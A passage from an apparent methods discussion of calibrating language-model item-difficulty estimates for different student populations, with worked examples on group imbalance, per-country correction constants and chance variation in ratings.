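Small groups have less influence on training. Suppose group A supplies 90 percent of the answers and group B 10 percent, and among students of equal ability, 50 percent of A and 35 percent of B answer an item correctly. A model that learns one rate for everyone will predict 48.5 percent, which is off by 1.5 percentage points for A and 13.5 for B. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that simulated students may represent minority and non-English-speaking students poorly, and Feng and colleagues warn that methods without varied student data may fit only one group. Reporting errors separately for each group would reveal this problem, which an overall average would mostly hide.

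### When to calibrate for a particular population

Brant and colleagues recommend leaving demographic and geographic words out of prompts for real exams, learning a single correction for all countries, and reviewing items whose ratings vary a lot when the country in the prompt changes.

Leaving out the country is sensible until someone shows that naming it improves the estimates, but the estimates will still have an implicit reference group.

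Reviewing items whose ratings vary widely between countries could find some real problems, but it needs a control for randomness. If ratings varied only by chance, following a bell curve, about ten of the 1,031 items would still have a variance at least 2.8 times the average. Running the same prompt seven times without changing the country name would show how much spread to expect by chance.

Adding the same constant to the estimates for every country is right for difficulty (b) on a common scale, except on items with DIF, but it can be badly wrong for percent correct. If a model gives the same percent-correct estimates for Hungary and the Philippines, a shared constant would leave them about 14 points too low for Hungary and 14 too high for the Philippines, on average across the twelve TIMSS items.

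A separate constant for each population is better when the populations differ by more than the uncertainty in the constants. Suppose the model's errors on single items have a standard deviation of 14 points and each country has ten items with known results. Each country's own constant then has a standard error of 14/√10, or 4.4 points, far less than the 14-point error from sharing one. But if the countries' true constants differed by only 4 points, a shared constant based on all 20 items would typically be off by 3.7 points, slightly less than separate constants. With 100 items from each country, separate constants would again be more accurate, with a typical error of 1.4 points compared with 2.2 for a shared one.

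The known results should come from recent students who resemble those taking the new test, and the test maker should check the correction on items not used to calculate it. The test maker then uses the students' country only to choose which results to base the correction on, and never has to name it in the prompt.
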